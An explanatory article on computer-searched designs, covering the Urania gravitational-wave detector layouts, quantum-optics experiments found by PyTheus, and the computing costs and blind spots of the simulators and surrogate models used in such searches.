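
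The 2025 search added up the logarithm of the strain noise across the target band, so halving the noise improved the score by the same amount at every frequency. It then applied the two penalties for excessive laser power. Finesse had to evaluate the band at separate points, and the team settled on 100. With fewer points, the search returned detectors with very narrow resonances exactly at the tested frequencies, which scored well but would have been nearly useless between those frequencies.

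### How Urania searched the grid

The search program, Urania, kept a pool of candidates on grids of different sizes. It began with random settings and improved them by gradient descent. It used Boltzmann selection to choose which candidate to work on next. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to exp(s/T), where s is its score and T is a number the user sets, so a candidate that scores T higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. Weaker candidates are still picked sometimes, which helps the search leave a local peak.

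Urania's optimiser had to estimate gradients from repeated runs because its simulator, Finesse, returns no derivatives. This doesn't fit with Caltech Experimental Gravity's statement that Urania computed exact gradients. With 500 adjustable numbers, estimating the gradient took about 500 extra runs for every step, which explains much of the 1.5 million CPU-hours that the project used. Researchers have since written a differentiable simulator that closely follows Finesse, and Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate Finesse.

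A finished candidate still contained dozens of parts that did little. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the early results "looked like alien things" and had no symmetry. The team therefore used a program to simplify the candidates. For each mirror or beam splitter, it set the transmission to its highest or lowest value and kept the change if the sensitivity hardly fell. This typically removed most of the lasers and squeezers. The team then deleted spaces that carried almost no signal and tuned the remaining numbers again.

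### The gains in each band

Urania found more than 50 layouts that beat the tuned version of Voyager, and the team published 50 of them online as the Detector Zoo. The team ran separate searches for different kinds of events because each kind produces waves in its own frequency band.

A wave weakens in proportion to the distance it has travelled. A detector that is k times as sensitive can therefore detect the same event k times as far away, and so covers k³ times the volume of space. Caltech Experimental Gravity gives the gains for black holes and neutron stars as volumes, while the news article *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* gives the gain for supernovae as a sensitivity. The table converts each figure into the other measure.

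| Target | Band | Sensitivity compared with tuned Voyager | Observable volume compared with tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging black holes | 20 Hz to 5 kHz | 1.3 to 1.7 times | 2 to 5 times |
| Supernovae | 200 Hz to 1 kHz | 1.6 times | about 4 times |
| Neutron stars just after merging | 800 Hz to 3 kHz | about 3.7 times | about 50 times |

The most often repeated figure, 50-fold, applies only to the best design for one narrow target. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe* says that the results could improve "the range of detectable signals by more than an order of magnitude". The volume increases by that much, but the distance increases less than fourfold.

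Quanta Magazine quotes a much smaller gain from Adhikari, who estimates that LIGO's sensitivity would have been "something like 10 or 15%" better if its builders had known the new ideas. This estimate is for a different detector, so it doesn't contradict the figures in the table.

### An L-shaped cavity with lasers at the side

In LIGO, the laser light enters through a central beam splitter, which sends half of it down each arm. In Urania's design for the broad band, the lasers instead shine directly into the arms from the side. The beam splitter at the corner transmits only 4.8% of the light and reflects the rest, so nearly all the light returning along one arm goes into the other. The two arms therefore work as one long cavity with a bend in it. The signal leaves in the small fraction of light that the beam splitter transmits.

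This arrangement gives operators one fewer quantity to control than a Michelson interferometer does. But the two lasers must stay extremely closely in step, which might be difficult with current technology. The team suggests splitting a single laser's beam near the corner and steering the two halves into the arms.

After leaving the corner, the light passes through a three-kilometre filter cavity on its way to the detector. The cavity helps reduce noise that the light itself causes. Light pushes on the mirrors, and random variations in its brightness make them move. The outgoing light carries the same variations, so a detector that measures the right mixture of the light's properties at each frequency can cancel much of the resulting noise. Russian physicists had worked out this principle decades earlier, but according to Quanta Magazine nobody had pursued it experimentally.

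Urania's version also has a leak. A one-way valve returns a little light from the filter cavity to the interferometer, where the light's pressure acts on the mirrors like a weak spring. At 30 Hz, the leak makes the detector 1.4 times as sensitive as it would be with the filter cavity sealed. An engineer might well have treated the leak as a defect and removed it.

### No Urania design has been built

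Nobody has published a report of building a Urania design, either as a full detector or as a tabletop model. Physicists have built a tabletop version of a related L-shaped interferometer, which people designed and published in 2023. The tabletop version's response to very slow changes agreed with the theory. This result mildly supports the idea of a bent cavity, but it doesn't test Urania's own layouts, which have more parts.

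Some simplified designs used very short cavities, and the team later calculated that heat-driven motion of the mirror coatings would cause unacceptably high noise in them. Longer cavities allow wider beams, which average this motion over more of the mirror's surface, so the team raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and ran the optimisation again. The new versions kept an advantage in quantum noise.

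Building one would also require great precision. Caltech Experimental Gravity reports that some reflectivities must be accurate to within about 0.1%, while changes of 10% in others make little difference. Operators could correct many errors by retuning other parts, as they do at LIGO.

### Designs that people have built and measured

Smaller devices are cheaper to test, and several unforeseen designs have worked in reality. One of the earliest was an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission of three small satellites. In the early 2000s, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved short programs whose commands extended a wire or changed its direction. An electromagnetic simulator scored each resulting shape. The highest-scoring designs were small, irregular tangles of bent wire.

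The group mounted its first evolved design on a mock-up of the satellite, in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes. Two of these antennas together had an efficiency of 93%, compared with 38% for two of the helical antennas a contractor had designed for the mission. NASA then changed the planned orbit, which changed the directions in which the antenna had to radiate. The group put the new requirements into the evaluator, searched again and had a new prototype in about a month. The second design went into space in 2006.

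Designers of optical chips use gradients instead of evolution. In 2015, Alexander Piggott, Jelena Vučković and colleagues at Stanford published a silicon device that sends light of two wavelengths, 1,300 and 1,550 nanometres, into separate channels. Their program could place or remove silicon almost anywhere in a square 2.8 micrometres wide. It needed only two simulations, one with light entering at the input and one with light entering backwards from the output, to find how the score depended on the material at every point in the square. The resulting pattern looks like irregular blots.

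The Stanford group made several copies and measured them. The devices lost about 2 decibels, so roughly 63% of the light got through, and less than 8% of it ended up in the wrong channel. This was respectable for what was then the smallest splitter of its kind, although a larger conventional device can lose less. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton published designs for wireless chips with similarly irregular metal patterns, which the group had also built and measured.

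### A quantum experiment that looked like a mistake

Krenn had used search to design physics experiments long before the detector project. His first program, MELVIN, arranged standard quantum-optics lab components in new orders and calculated the result. In Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, he recalls studying its output in 2016 and thinking that one solution had to come from a bug. According to *When AI meets quantum information* (2026), the program found previously unknown layouts for several entangled states.

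Entangled particles share a single quantum state, so measurements on them are correlated in ways that separate descriptions of each particle could not explain. In the early 1990s, Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to entangle photons that had never interacted. Their scheme starts with two entangled pairs, A with B and C with D. A joint measurement on B and C then leaves A and D entangled.

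In 2021, Krenn's group began using PyTheus, a program that describes an experiment as a graph. Each point stands for a photon's path, and each line for a crystal that can emit a pair of photons into the two paths it joins. Each line has a weight, and a colour at each end that represents a property of the photon, such as its polarisation. Krenn says that switching to this description made the search orders of magnitude faster.

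The experimenters count only the runs in which exactly one photon arrives on each path. This can happen in as many ways as there are sets of lines that touch every point exactly once. The amplitude of an outcome c, whose squared size gives the outcome's probability, is

a(c) = Σ_M Π_{e in M} w_e.

The sum runs over every such set M that produces the colours in c, and the product multiplies the weights of the lines in that set. PyTheus starts from a graph with every possible line, adjusts the weights until the outcomes match the desired state, and removes unnecessary lines. The detector search works the same way, with partly reflecting mirrors in place of the weighted lines.

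When Sören Arlt, a student of Krenn's, asked for entanglement between A and D, the program returned a set-up that looked nothing like Zeilinger's. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine. A graph with four lines is enough to show how such a result is possible:

| Crystal | Photons it emits |
|---|---|
| A–B | A in colour 0, B in colour 0 |
| C–D | C in colour 0, D in colour 0 |
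| A–C | A in colour 1, C in colour 0 |
| B–D | B in colour 0, D in colour 1 |

Each path can receive exactly one photon in only two ways. If the first two crystals fire, the photons in A and D both have colour 0. If the last two fire, they both have colour 1. The photons in B and C have colour 0 either way, so they don't reveal which crystals fired. The two possibilities therefore combine into one state in which A and D are entangled, although no crystal joins A to D or emits an entangled pair.

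Krenn's group checked the program's design with a separate mathematical analysis. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked. This is the clearest example in this section of a design that the program's developers disbelieved and a laboratory then confirmed. It was also an easy test for the simulator, because the quantum theory of a few photons is very well established and the calculation leaves out little that could change the answer.

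### Programs that produce families of experiments

PyTheus solves one problem at a time. If physicists want the same kind of state with six photons instead of four, they have to run the search again, and the second graph may not resemble the first. In *Meta-designing quantum experiments with language models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a computer program that produces the set-up for a state of any size. They call this meta-design.

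One known program of this kind produces a state in which n photons all have colour 0 or all have colour 1, for any even n. It places the photons in a ring, joins each one to the next with a line, and alternates the colours of the lines. There are only two ways to choose lines so that each photon is on exactly one, which are to take every odd line or every even line. Each choice contains lines of only one colour, so all the photons have the same colour, whether n is 4 or 400. The program is a single loop, and a person who reads it can see why the design works.

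The model receives the desired states for a few small sizes and writes a program that should reproduce them and extend to larger ones. Training examples are easy to generate by writing random programs and computing the states they produce, but finding a program that produces given states is hard for people and for ordinary search. The researchers can test a proposed program by running it for sizes the model was not given.

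Gragera Garcés (2026), in *Meta-design*, reports that, within the limits of its training, the model produced several designs that yield the desired states, including some that physicists had not known. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* stresses that researchers can read the code and find the idea behind it. These results are calculations, however, and laboratories struggle to control a dozen photons, so a rule that holds for 400 on paper is of little immediate use to them.

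### Did the designers put the answer there?

*Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence*, a review of the field published in *Nature* on 2 September 2026, treats design as a search for the best points in a vast space of hardware configurations. It describes a recent move from tuning a handful of parameters to proposing entirely new layouts. Because people define the space, a sceptic can say that Krenn and colleagues put all 50 detectors into the grid when they chose its parts, and that the computer only retrieved them.

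This is true in one sense. Urania could not have used a component that the grid lacks, and it could not have discovered a new law of physics, because Finesse contains only the known ones. But a grid can contain a design without anyone knowing which configuration it is. Caltech Experimental Gravity estimates that a five-by-five grid has 10^30 configurations. Picking out one of them takes about 100 yes-or-no answers, since 2^100 is about 10^30. If a trillion of the configurations are equally good, finding any one of those still takes about 60. The search had to get these answers from the simulator, because the people who built the grid did not supply them.

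The same arithmetic shows how much people can contribute. If they supply a template in which good designs are a thousand times more common, the search needs only about ten fewer answers, but the expected number of random trials falls by a factor of a thousand. Krenn's switch to graphs and the change to a larger class of functions in the uncertainty inequality both had this kind of effect. A search's success therefore depends partly on how people describe the possible designs, and reports that credit only the algorithm leave out much of the work.

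In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of surprising results from AI systems and argue that search driven by rewards can create knowledge that people did not have. In one account, from a 2016 Go match, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move so unusual that professional players suspected an operator's error. Players had known the rules that allow this move for centuries, but nobody would credit its discovery to whoever wrote them. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard opening patterns in the corners and then abandoned some of them for its own. Urania likewise rediscovered many known techniques along with the unfamiliar ones. The accounts can show that such discoveries happen, but not how often, because they were collected for being surprising.

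A more serious doubt is whether experts overlooked these designs or had good reasons to avoid them. Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist at the University of Toronto, told Quanta Magazine that anything new from the program is something that "thousands of people failed to do". Yet those people were trying to build a detector that operators could align, control and keep running, and the score covers few of these demands. An engineer who rejects a layout because it would be hard to control may never write it down. Klimesch, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, describes the biases of AI-based methods as "distinct from those of human experts", a more careful claim than saying they have none. Someone would have to build a design to find out whether the experts' biases or the program's were more useful.

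### Is a design that nobody understands a discovery?

Physicists want to know why things work, not just that they do. In *Artificial Inspiration*, Wengenmayr reports the common worry that a black box undermines that aim. Applied to the Detector Zoo, the worry is that a list of 50 good settings is at best useful engineering, and adds nothing to physics until someone can explain why the settings work.

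These designs are easier to study, however, than a neural network, whose answer comes from millions of learned numbers with no individual meaning. A detector layout consists of mirrors and lasers that obey known equations, and researchers can change the simulator to see what matters. Urania's design for supernovae includes a 17-metre cavity between mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. The team set the mass of every mirror to infinity, so that light could no longer move the mirrors, and compared the result with the original design. This showed that light pressure amplifies the gravitational-wave signal about a thousandfold while adding only a little noise. The team could then describe the design as a new version of the optical spring, an effect that physicists already knew from LIGO.

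This kind of analysis took months and required much simplification, which can make a design less sensitive. In the design for merged neutron stars, the team accepted half the sensitivity in return for a layout they could understand. Because the observable volume depends on the cube of sensitivity, this reduced it by seven-eighths. People who want to understand a design may therefore prefer a different version from people who want to detect as many events as possible.

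The explanations also make some of the claims look too strong. Krenn and colleagues write in their abstract that "entirely new physics ideas" are at the core of the best designs. Quanta Magazine reports that the filter cavity probably relies on the old Russian theory, and Steinberg says in the same article that AI has yet to invent new concepts. The search seems to have combined known effects in new ways and extended some of them, as with the modified optical spring. That is still more than tuning, and human inventors often work the same way.

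A design can be useful even if nobody can explain it. Sengupta has said that people can't really understand his group's wireless chips but that the chips can work better than conventional ones, and measurements can confirm this without a theory. When nobody has built the device, an explanation provides a second reason, besides the simulation, to expect it to work. The separate analysis of the entanglement experiment provided one before the team in Nanjing built it. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light says that many of Urania's techniques are still "completely alien" to the researchers, so the simulator is the only evidence that designs using them will work.

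## What detail costs and what simulators leave out

The detector search used about 1.5 million CPU-hours on a simulator that only tracks light through a few dozen parts. Simulators of air, molecules or walking robots often have much more to compute. They divide space into small cells or matter into atoms, then update everything over many short time steps. Finer detail usually requires both more cells and more steps, so computing time rises faster than the level of detail.

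### Why halving the grid spacing costs 16 times as much

Suppose a program simulates the air in a box of volume V for a time T. It divides the box into cubes of side h, which makes V/h³ cells. An explicit solver works out each cell's next state from the present states of that cell and its neighbours, so a disturbance can cross only about one cell per step. If the air moves at speed u, the time step Δt must therefore satisfy

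u Δt / h ≤ 1.

With longer steps, errors grow until the results are useless. The run needs at least uT/h steps, and its cost is proportional to the number of cells times the number of steps:

cost ∝ (V/h³) × (uT/h) = VuT/h⁴.

Halving the grid spacing h gives 8 times as many cells and twice as many steps, so the run takes 16 times as much computation. *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (Yang and Griffin, 2020) uses the same limit on the time step. It also cites an older rule of thumb that the number of steps grows as the cube root of the number of cells, which also gives twice as many steps when h is halved.

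The factor is 8 in two dimensions. Implicit solvers, which solve for all the cells together, can take longer time steps, but each step needs more computation. Engineers can also greatly reduce the computation by using small cells only where the flow changes sharply.

Accuracy improves more slowly than the amount of computing grows. In a typical second-order solver, halving the grid spacing cuts the grid error by a factor of four. Cutting that error by a factor of 100 takes a grid ten times finer and 10,000 times the computing. A finer grid doesn't reduce errors from a wrong material property or a missing force.

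### A budget for 100,000 candidates

If one candidate takes 10 core-minutes to simulate, 100,000 candidates take about 16,700 core-hours. The table shows the effect of refining the grid.

| Grid spacing | Time per candidate | Total for 100,000 candidates | On 1,000 cores | Candidates within the original budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 core-minutes | 16,700 core-hours | 17 hours | 100,000 |
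| Halved once | 160 core-minutes | 267,000 core-hours | 11 days | 6,250 |
| Halved twice | 43 core-hours | 4.3 million core-hours | 6 months | 391 |

A search with 391 candidates may be enough to tune two or three settings, but an evolutionary search with a population of 100 would use them all before finishing its fourth generation.

### The cost of simulating air

Airflow simulators range from very simple to extremely detailed. A vortex-lattice program treats a wing as a thin sheet. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) divides the sheet into 800 panels and solves for the 800 vortex strengths that make air flow along the wing instead of through it. A laptop can solve that many linear equations in under a second. The program has no grid in the surrounding air and does not solve the Navier–Stokes equations, the general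 equations of fluid motion, so it can't predict when the flow will break away from the wing and cause a stall.

Most engineers use a method called RANS, which solves for the average flow and replaces the turbulent eddies with a statistical model. *Airfoil2Vec* (2026) applies it to two-dimensional sections of a racing car's front wing, *SuperWing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) to aircraft wings, and *DrivAerNet++* (2024) to about 8,000 whole cars. In *A Low-Fidelity Method for Aerofoil Shape Optimisation for Curvilinear Blade Kinematics*, Irwin, Toal and Krishna (2026) use an unsteady version, which tracks how the average flow changes over time, for a rotor whose blades change pitch as they circle.

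Large-eddy simulation (LES) computes the larger eddies and models only the small ones. *DrivAerML* (Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues, 2024) simulated 500 cars with a hybrid method that uses RANS close to the surface and LES where the flow has separated. *HiLiftAeroML* (Ashton, Clark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an airliner with its flaps extended, using wall-modelled LES, which replaces only the thinnest layer next to the surface with a model. Direct numerical simulation computes every eddy.

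| Method | Simulated object | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Vortex lattice | Glider wing | Under a second (estimate) |
| RANS, 2D | Section of a racing car's wing | 1.6 core-hours |
| RANS, 3D | Aircraft wing | About 16 core-hours |
| RANS, 3D | Whole car | About 375 core-hours |
| Unsteady RANS, 2D | Four-bladed rotor | 2,400 core-hours |
| Hybrid RANS-LES | Whole car | About 61,000 core-hours |
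| Wall-modelled LES | Airliner with flaps extended | 432 GPU-hours on average |

The figures for the aircraft wing and the RANS car are totals divided by the number of simulations. GPU-hours are not comparable with core-hours, because one GPU does the work of many processor cores.

Simulating a whole car with the hybrid method takes about 160 times as much computing time as with RANS, partly because it uses finer grids. *DrivAerNet* (2024) describes 4,000 hybrid simulations as computationally prohibitive. At 61,000 core-hours each, they would take about 250 million core-hours. A search of 100,000 candidates would take 6.1 billion, enough to occupy a million cores for more than eight months.

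Much of the extra computation comes from simulating the flow over time. A RANS solver repeats its calculation until the average flow settles. *Fluid Intelligence* (2025) assumes this takes 2,000 repetitions. The rotor simulation takes 2,000 steps per revolution for 30 revolutions, or 60,000 steps. It needs about 150 times as much computation as the three-dimensional wing simulation, even though it is only two-dimensional.

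Computing time also depends on the design being simulated. In Ashton and colleagues' airliner simulations, the median run took 150 GPU-hours with the aircraft pitched up by 4 degrees and 559 at 22 degrees, where the flow separates and takes longer to average. Individual runs ranged from 24 to 3,161 GPU-hours. A search that tries many stalled wings may therefore use most of its computing time on designs it will reject.

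Direct simulation is impractical for most vehicles because the flow spans too wide a range of scales. A car is metres long, but the eddies next to its surface are tiny, and the run must cover several seconds in very short steps. The range widens with the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the fluid's viscosity. Yang and Griffin estimate that, for flow along a flat plate, a tenfold increase in Reynolds number requires about 800 times as much computation for direct simulation but only about 14 times as much for wall-modelled LES. *A Massively Parallel Hybridizable Discontinuous Galerkin Solver for Direct Numerical Simulation* (2026) reports direct simulations of a short section of wing that took about two hours each on GPUs. Ashton and colleagues expect direct simulation of a full-size road vehicle to remain too computationally demanding "for decades to come".

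Less extreme methods have become practical faster than some people expected. *Performance of wall-modeled LES with boundary-layer-conforming grids for external aerodynamics* (2021) judged that a billion grid points would make the method infeasible for routine industrial use. Five years later, the airliner study ran more than 1,800 cases with 300 to 500 million cells each, and the median case took about 11 hours on 32 GPUs. But those cases simulated wind-tunnel conditions, and the 2021 paper estimates that real flight needs roughly ten times as many grid points.

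The extra detail doesn't always change the design much. Irwin and colleagues compared a month-long search using unsteady RANS with a simple method that took two minutes. The long search raised the rotor's hovering efficiency by 67% and the simple method raised it by 51%, both measured in the detailed simulator. This comparison favors the simple method, because its rules came partly from studying the blade that the long search had found. But the rules also improved rotors with other numbers and sizes of blades, so a long search may be worthwhile if people can learn a reusable rule from the result.

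### The cost of simulating molecules

Chemists face a similar choice between accuracy and size. According to Du, in *The Scientist and the Simulator*, computers can solve the equations of quantum physics for only tens of atoms. Density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the electrons as a cloud, can handle hundreds. Force fields, which replace the electrons with simple formulas for the forces between atoms, can handle millions.

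The limits come from how computing time grows with the number of atoms, n. The time for a force-field calculation grows roughly in proportion to n. For standard DFT it grows as n³, and for the most widely used form of coupled cluster, a very accurate quantum method, as n⁷. Doubling the number of atoms therefore multiplies the time by about 2, 8 and 128, respectively. If a coupled-cluster calculation took one hour for 10 atoms, it would take almost two years for 40.

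Open Molecules 2025, a data set from Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, contains more than 100 million DFT calculations, each for a single fixed arrangement of up to 350 atoms. Together they took about six billion core-hours, or around 60 core-hours each.

A force field takes little enough computation to simulate atoms moving. In a day, one modern graphics card can simulate roughly a microsecond of the motion of a protein in water, about 23,000 atoms in total. Chemical bonds vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only a few millionths of a nanosecond, so a microsecond takes about 250 million steps. Some proteins take a millisecond to fold, which the same card would need almost three years to simulate. Ordinary force fields also can't model bonds forming or breaking, so a search for a new catalyst needs a quantum method for the reaction itself.

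### Thousands of robots on one GPU

Robot simulators can be much faster because they represent a robot as a few dozen rigid parts instead of millions of cells. GPUs run the same calculation on many sets of numbers at once, so they can simulate thousands of copies of a robot. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal by simulating 4,096 copies of it on one GPU. The robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about 20. The 20-minute run covered about a month of simulated robot time, and the resulting policy worked on the real robot.

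Running copies in parallel doesn't make the physics less accurate, but these simulators also get much of their speed from simplifying it. They typically treat the legs as perfectly stiff and replace detailed part shapes with simple solids such as boxes and capsules. They approximate contact forces, often stopping after a fixed number of iterations, and leave out air flow, loose gears and stretching cables unless the user adds them. Many simulators that run on ordinary processors make the same simplifications. These may be harmless for walking on a hard floor, but they matter more for handling cloth or fitting a tight plug into a socket.

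Published speeds can mislead for the same reason. Genesis is another GPU simulator, and in December 2024 its developers advertised a speed of 43 million steps per second for a robot arm. Stone Tao, who develops a competing simulator, found that the arm stood still for most of this benchmark and that the program did not check for collisions between the arm's own parts. Genesis was much slower in his more realistic tests.

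### Random simulators and repeated runs

Many simulators include randomness, such as the arrival times of jobs at a data centre or the bumps under a robot's feet. One run of a candidate then gives a noisy score. If the scores have standard deviation σ, the average of n independent runs has a standard error of

σ/√n.

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Suppose σ is 10 points and two candidates differ by one point on average. With one run each, the difference has a standard error of 14 points, so the worse candidate scores higher almost half the time. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes 800 runs of each candidate. Engineers can often avoid many of those runs by giving both candidates the same random inputs, such as the same jobs or the same bumps. If the two sets of scores then have a correlation of 0.9, 80 runs of each candidate are enough.

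Simulations of turbulent flow have the same problem even without random inputs, because drag fluctuates as eddies form and drift away. Ashton and colleagues simulated each car until the estimated error in its average drag coefficient fell to 0.0015, so two cars whose coefficients differ by 0.001 could still be ranked in the wrong order.

Giving every candidate the same number of runs wastes many of them on obvious losers. Optimal computing budget allocation, which Chun-Hung Chen introduced in the mid-1990s, aims to maximise the chance of picking the true best candidate from a list. Let b be the best candidate so far, δ_i the gap between its average score and that of candidate i, and σ_i the standard deviation of candidate i's scores. For any two candidates i and j other than b, the numbers of runs should satisfy

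N_i / N_j = (σ_i/δ_i)² / (σ_j/δ_j)²,

and the best candidate should get

N_b = σ_b √(Σ N_i²/σ_i²),

where the sum covers all the others. Candidates with noisy scores or scores close to the best therefore get more runs. The table divides 1,000 runs among four candidates whose scores all have a standard deviation of 10.

| Candidate | Average score | Gap to the best | Equal division | Optimal allocation |
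|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | – | 250 | 458 |
| B | 48 | 2 | 250 | 452 |
| C | 45 | 5 | 250 | 72 |
| D | 40 | 10 | 250 | 18 |

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of choosing the wrong candidate falls from about 1.3% to about 0.13% with no extra computing. Nobody knows the gaps in advance, so the program gives each candidate a few runs, estimates the gaps, assigns another batch of runs and repeats. The basic rule assumes a fixed list of candidates, but most searches keep adding new ones.

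Averaging repeated runs removes only random error. If the simulator overestimates the grip of a robot's feet, the average of a million runs will be very precise but still based on too much grip.

### Limits that more computing does not remove

Some errors come from quantities that nobody has measured. A walking simulator, for example, needs the friction between foot and floor, which it can't compute. Engineers can measure the friction and adjust the simulator to match, which is called calibration, but a new design may use a joint or material that nobody has measured.

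A simulator can also leave out a physical effect altogether, which is a problem only when a candidate's performance depends on that effect. Even direct simulation of turbulence usually treats a gas as a smooth substance and ignores the random motion of its molecules. *Molecular Fluctuations Inhibit Intermittency in Compressible Turbulence* (2025) includes that motion, using about 15,000 GPU-hours, and reports that the motion makes extreme bursts in the smallest eddies less common. A wing designer can probably ignore this, since lift depends mainly on much larger eddies.

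In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so predictions eventually fail even when the equations are right. If an error grows tenfold every second and starts at one millionth of the tolerable size, the prediction lasts six seconds. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller adds only three seconds. Averages are often much easier to predict, so a simulator may give a wing's average lift accurately even though it can't predict where each eddy will be. A design that relies on one precisely timed event is much harder to test in a simulator.

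Chaos also undermines gradient descent. A slight change to a wing's shape soon produces a different pattern of eddies, so the computed derivatives become enormous even if the average lift barely changes. *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization of unsteady flapping wings* (2026) concludes that this makes gradient-based design with detailed simulators impractical for chaotic flows. RANS avoids the problem by computing only the average flow. Gradient-free searches still work, but they need so many runs that designers can vary only a few parameters.

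For living cells, the rules are incomplete. Du contrasts a cell with a gas, whose behaviour can be predicted from its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. A human cell contains about ten billion protein molecules, with somewhere between 130,000 and 650,000 types of interaction among them. Their details don't average out as they do in a gas, because a change in one type of molecule can decide whether the cell becomes cancerous.

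In 2012, Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues at Stanford modelled *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes, by combining 28 smaller models based on hundreds of publications. The combined model correctly predicted whether the cell could survive without a given gene in 79% of cases. Simulating one cell cycle took about ten hours on a single core, so computing power was not the main obstacle, and a faster computer would not have corrected the wrong predictions.

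### Good designs that a simulator rejects

Missing physics can make a design look better or worse than it is. Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, found both effects when they evolved flapping wings. They considered detailed flow simulation too slow for testing many designs, so their simulator treats each wing as a row of flat blades. It leaves out wake capture, the force on a wing as it meets the air it disturbed on the previous stroke.

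They built 13 of the evolved wings and measured the lift. The wing with the highest predicted lift, 13.9 grams, produced only 4.4. The one with the lowest, 2.9 grams, produced 10.1, the most of any wing and well above the 6.4 grams of the best hand-designed one. All five wings predicted to produce more than 10 grams produced less than 5. Across the 13, the rank correlation between predicted and measured lift was −0.65, so a higher prediction usually meant less lift. Wake capture may not be the only cause, since a few flat blades can only approximate a flexible wing.

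Rosser and colleagues found their best wing only because they built designs from across the range of predictions. If they had built only the top few, they would have concluded that the method produces poor wings.

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex ran an evolutionary search directly on a chip, so no simulator restricted what it could find. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a ten-by-ten block of cells and no clock. The search program loaded each candidate onto the chip, played the tones and scored the output. After a few thousand generations over several weeks, the circuit separated the tones almost perfectly.

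The task is difficult because the cells switch in billionths of a second, while one cycle of the tones lasts a tenth of a millisecond or more. An engineer would normally add a clock or external components to measure such long times, but the evolved circuit had neither. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed their values. These cells apparently affected their neighbours through the chip's power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

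An ordinary digital simulator represents each cell as a logic function with a fixed delay and leaves out those side effects. It would have given this circuit a low score, and the search would have discarded it and its ancestors. The same simulator could also give a high score to a circuit that fails on a real chip because its wires interfere with each other.

The evolved circuit depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded it onto another part of the same chip, its performance dropped, although a little more evolution restored it. It also worked reliably only within the temperature range of the search, about 10 °C wide. Digital designers ignore these analogue effects partly because they vary from chip to chip. A simulator that leaves them out may therefore reject a working circuit, but it favours designs that a factory can copy.

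## Cheaper models that stand in for the simulator

When engineers can run a detailed simulator only a few hundred times, they often test most designs on a faster model, called a surrogate. This is a formula or neural network that they fit to results the simulator has already produced. It estimates what the simulator would return for a given design, usually within seconds. It normally reproduces the simulator's errors and adds some of its own.

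Suppose an engineer wants the best thickness for a lamp arm, between 1 and 9 millimetres, and each simulator run takes a day. Runs at 1, 2 and 3 millimetres give scores of 1, 6 and 9. The engineer fits a straight line, which misses the three scores by less than half a point on average. The line predicts the highest score, 33, at 9 millimetres, so the engineer runs the simulator there and gets −15. No straight line comes close to all four results, but a parabola passes through them exactly and peaks at 4 millimetres. A fifth run, at 4 millimetres, scores 10, as the parabola predicted.

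The line was accurate on the data used to fit it, but its prediction for the design chosen with it was off by 48 points. Most surrogate methods repeat this cycle of fitting, querying and correcting, although few real simulators follow such a simple curve.

### When a surrogate saves computing

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of searching for aerodynamic shapes on 103 tasks, each with its own surrogate. It lists how long one evaluation takes with the surrogate and with the simulator it imitates.

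| Design | Surrogate | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Wing section (2D) | 1.2 milliseconds, CPU | 0.5 seconds, CPU |
| Transonic wing | 0.14 seconds, CPU | 50 minutes, GPU |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | 1.2 seconds, CPU | 68 minutes, GPU |
| Passenger car | 72 seconds, CPU | 90 hours, CPU |
| Delta wing | 0.1 seconds, GPU | 450 hours, CPU |

These times don't include generating the training data. The surrogate for the combat aircraft was trained on 3,570 full simulations, which take roughly 4,000 GPU-hours at the listed speed. A sample search in the benchmark's documentation uses 3,000 evaluations. For a single search of that length, running the full simulator for every evaluation would take less computing than building the surrogate.

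If a surrogate takes almost no computing power to run, it generally saves computing only when the search needs more evaluations than the training set contains. The combat-aircraft surrogate is worthwhile because many searches reuse it. The training simulations also don't depend on each other, so a large computer can run them all at once, whereas most searches need one result before choosing the next candidate.

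### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer training runs because it chooses each one using the results so far. Its surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which returns a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ for every candidate. Suppose the simulator has tested one design and returned a score y. For another candidate, the prediction is

μ = m + ρ(y − m), σ = s√(1 − ρ²),

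where m and s are the average score and the spread that the user expected before any runs. The correlation ρ is close to 1 for a candidate very similar to the tested design and falls towards 0 as the two become less alike. The surrogate is therefore nearly certain about close copies of the tested design and returns to the user's first guess for unfamiliar ones. With more results, the calculation uses matrices but works the same way.

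The program must then decide which candidate to simulate next. A common rule picks the one with the greatest expected improvement, the average amount by which it would beat the best score so far, f*, counting any result below f* as zero. For a normal distribution this is

EI = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ,

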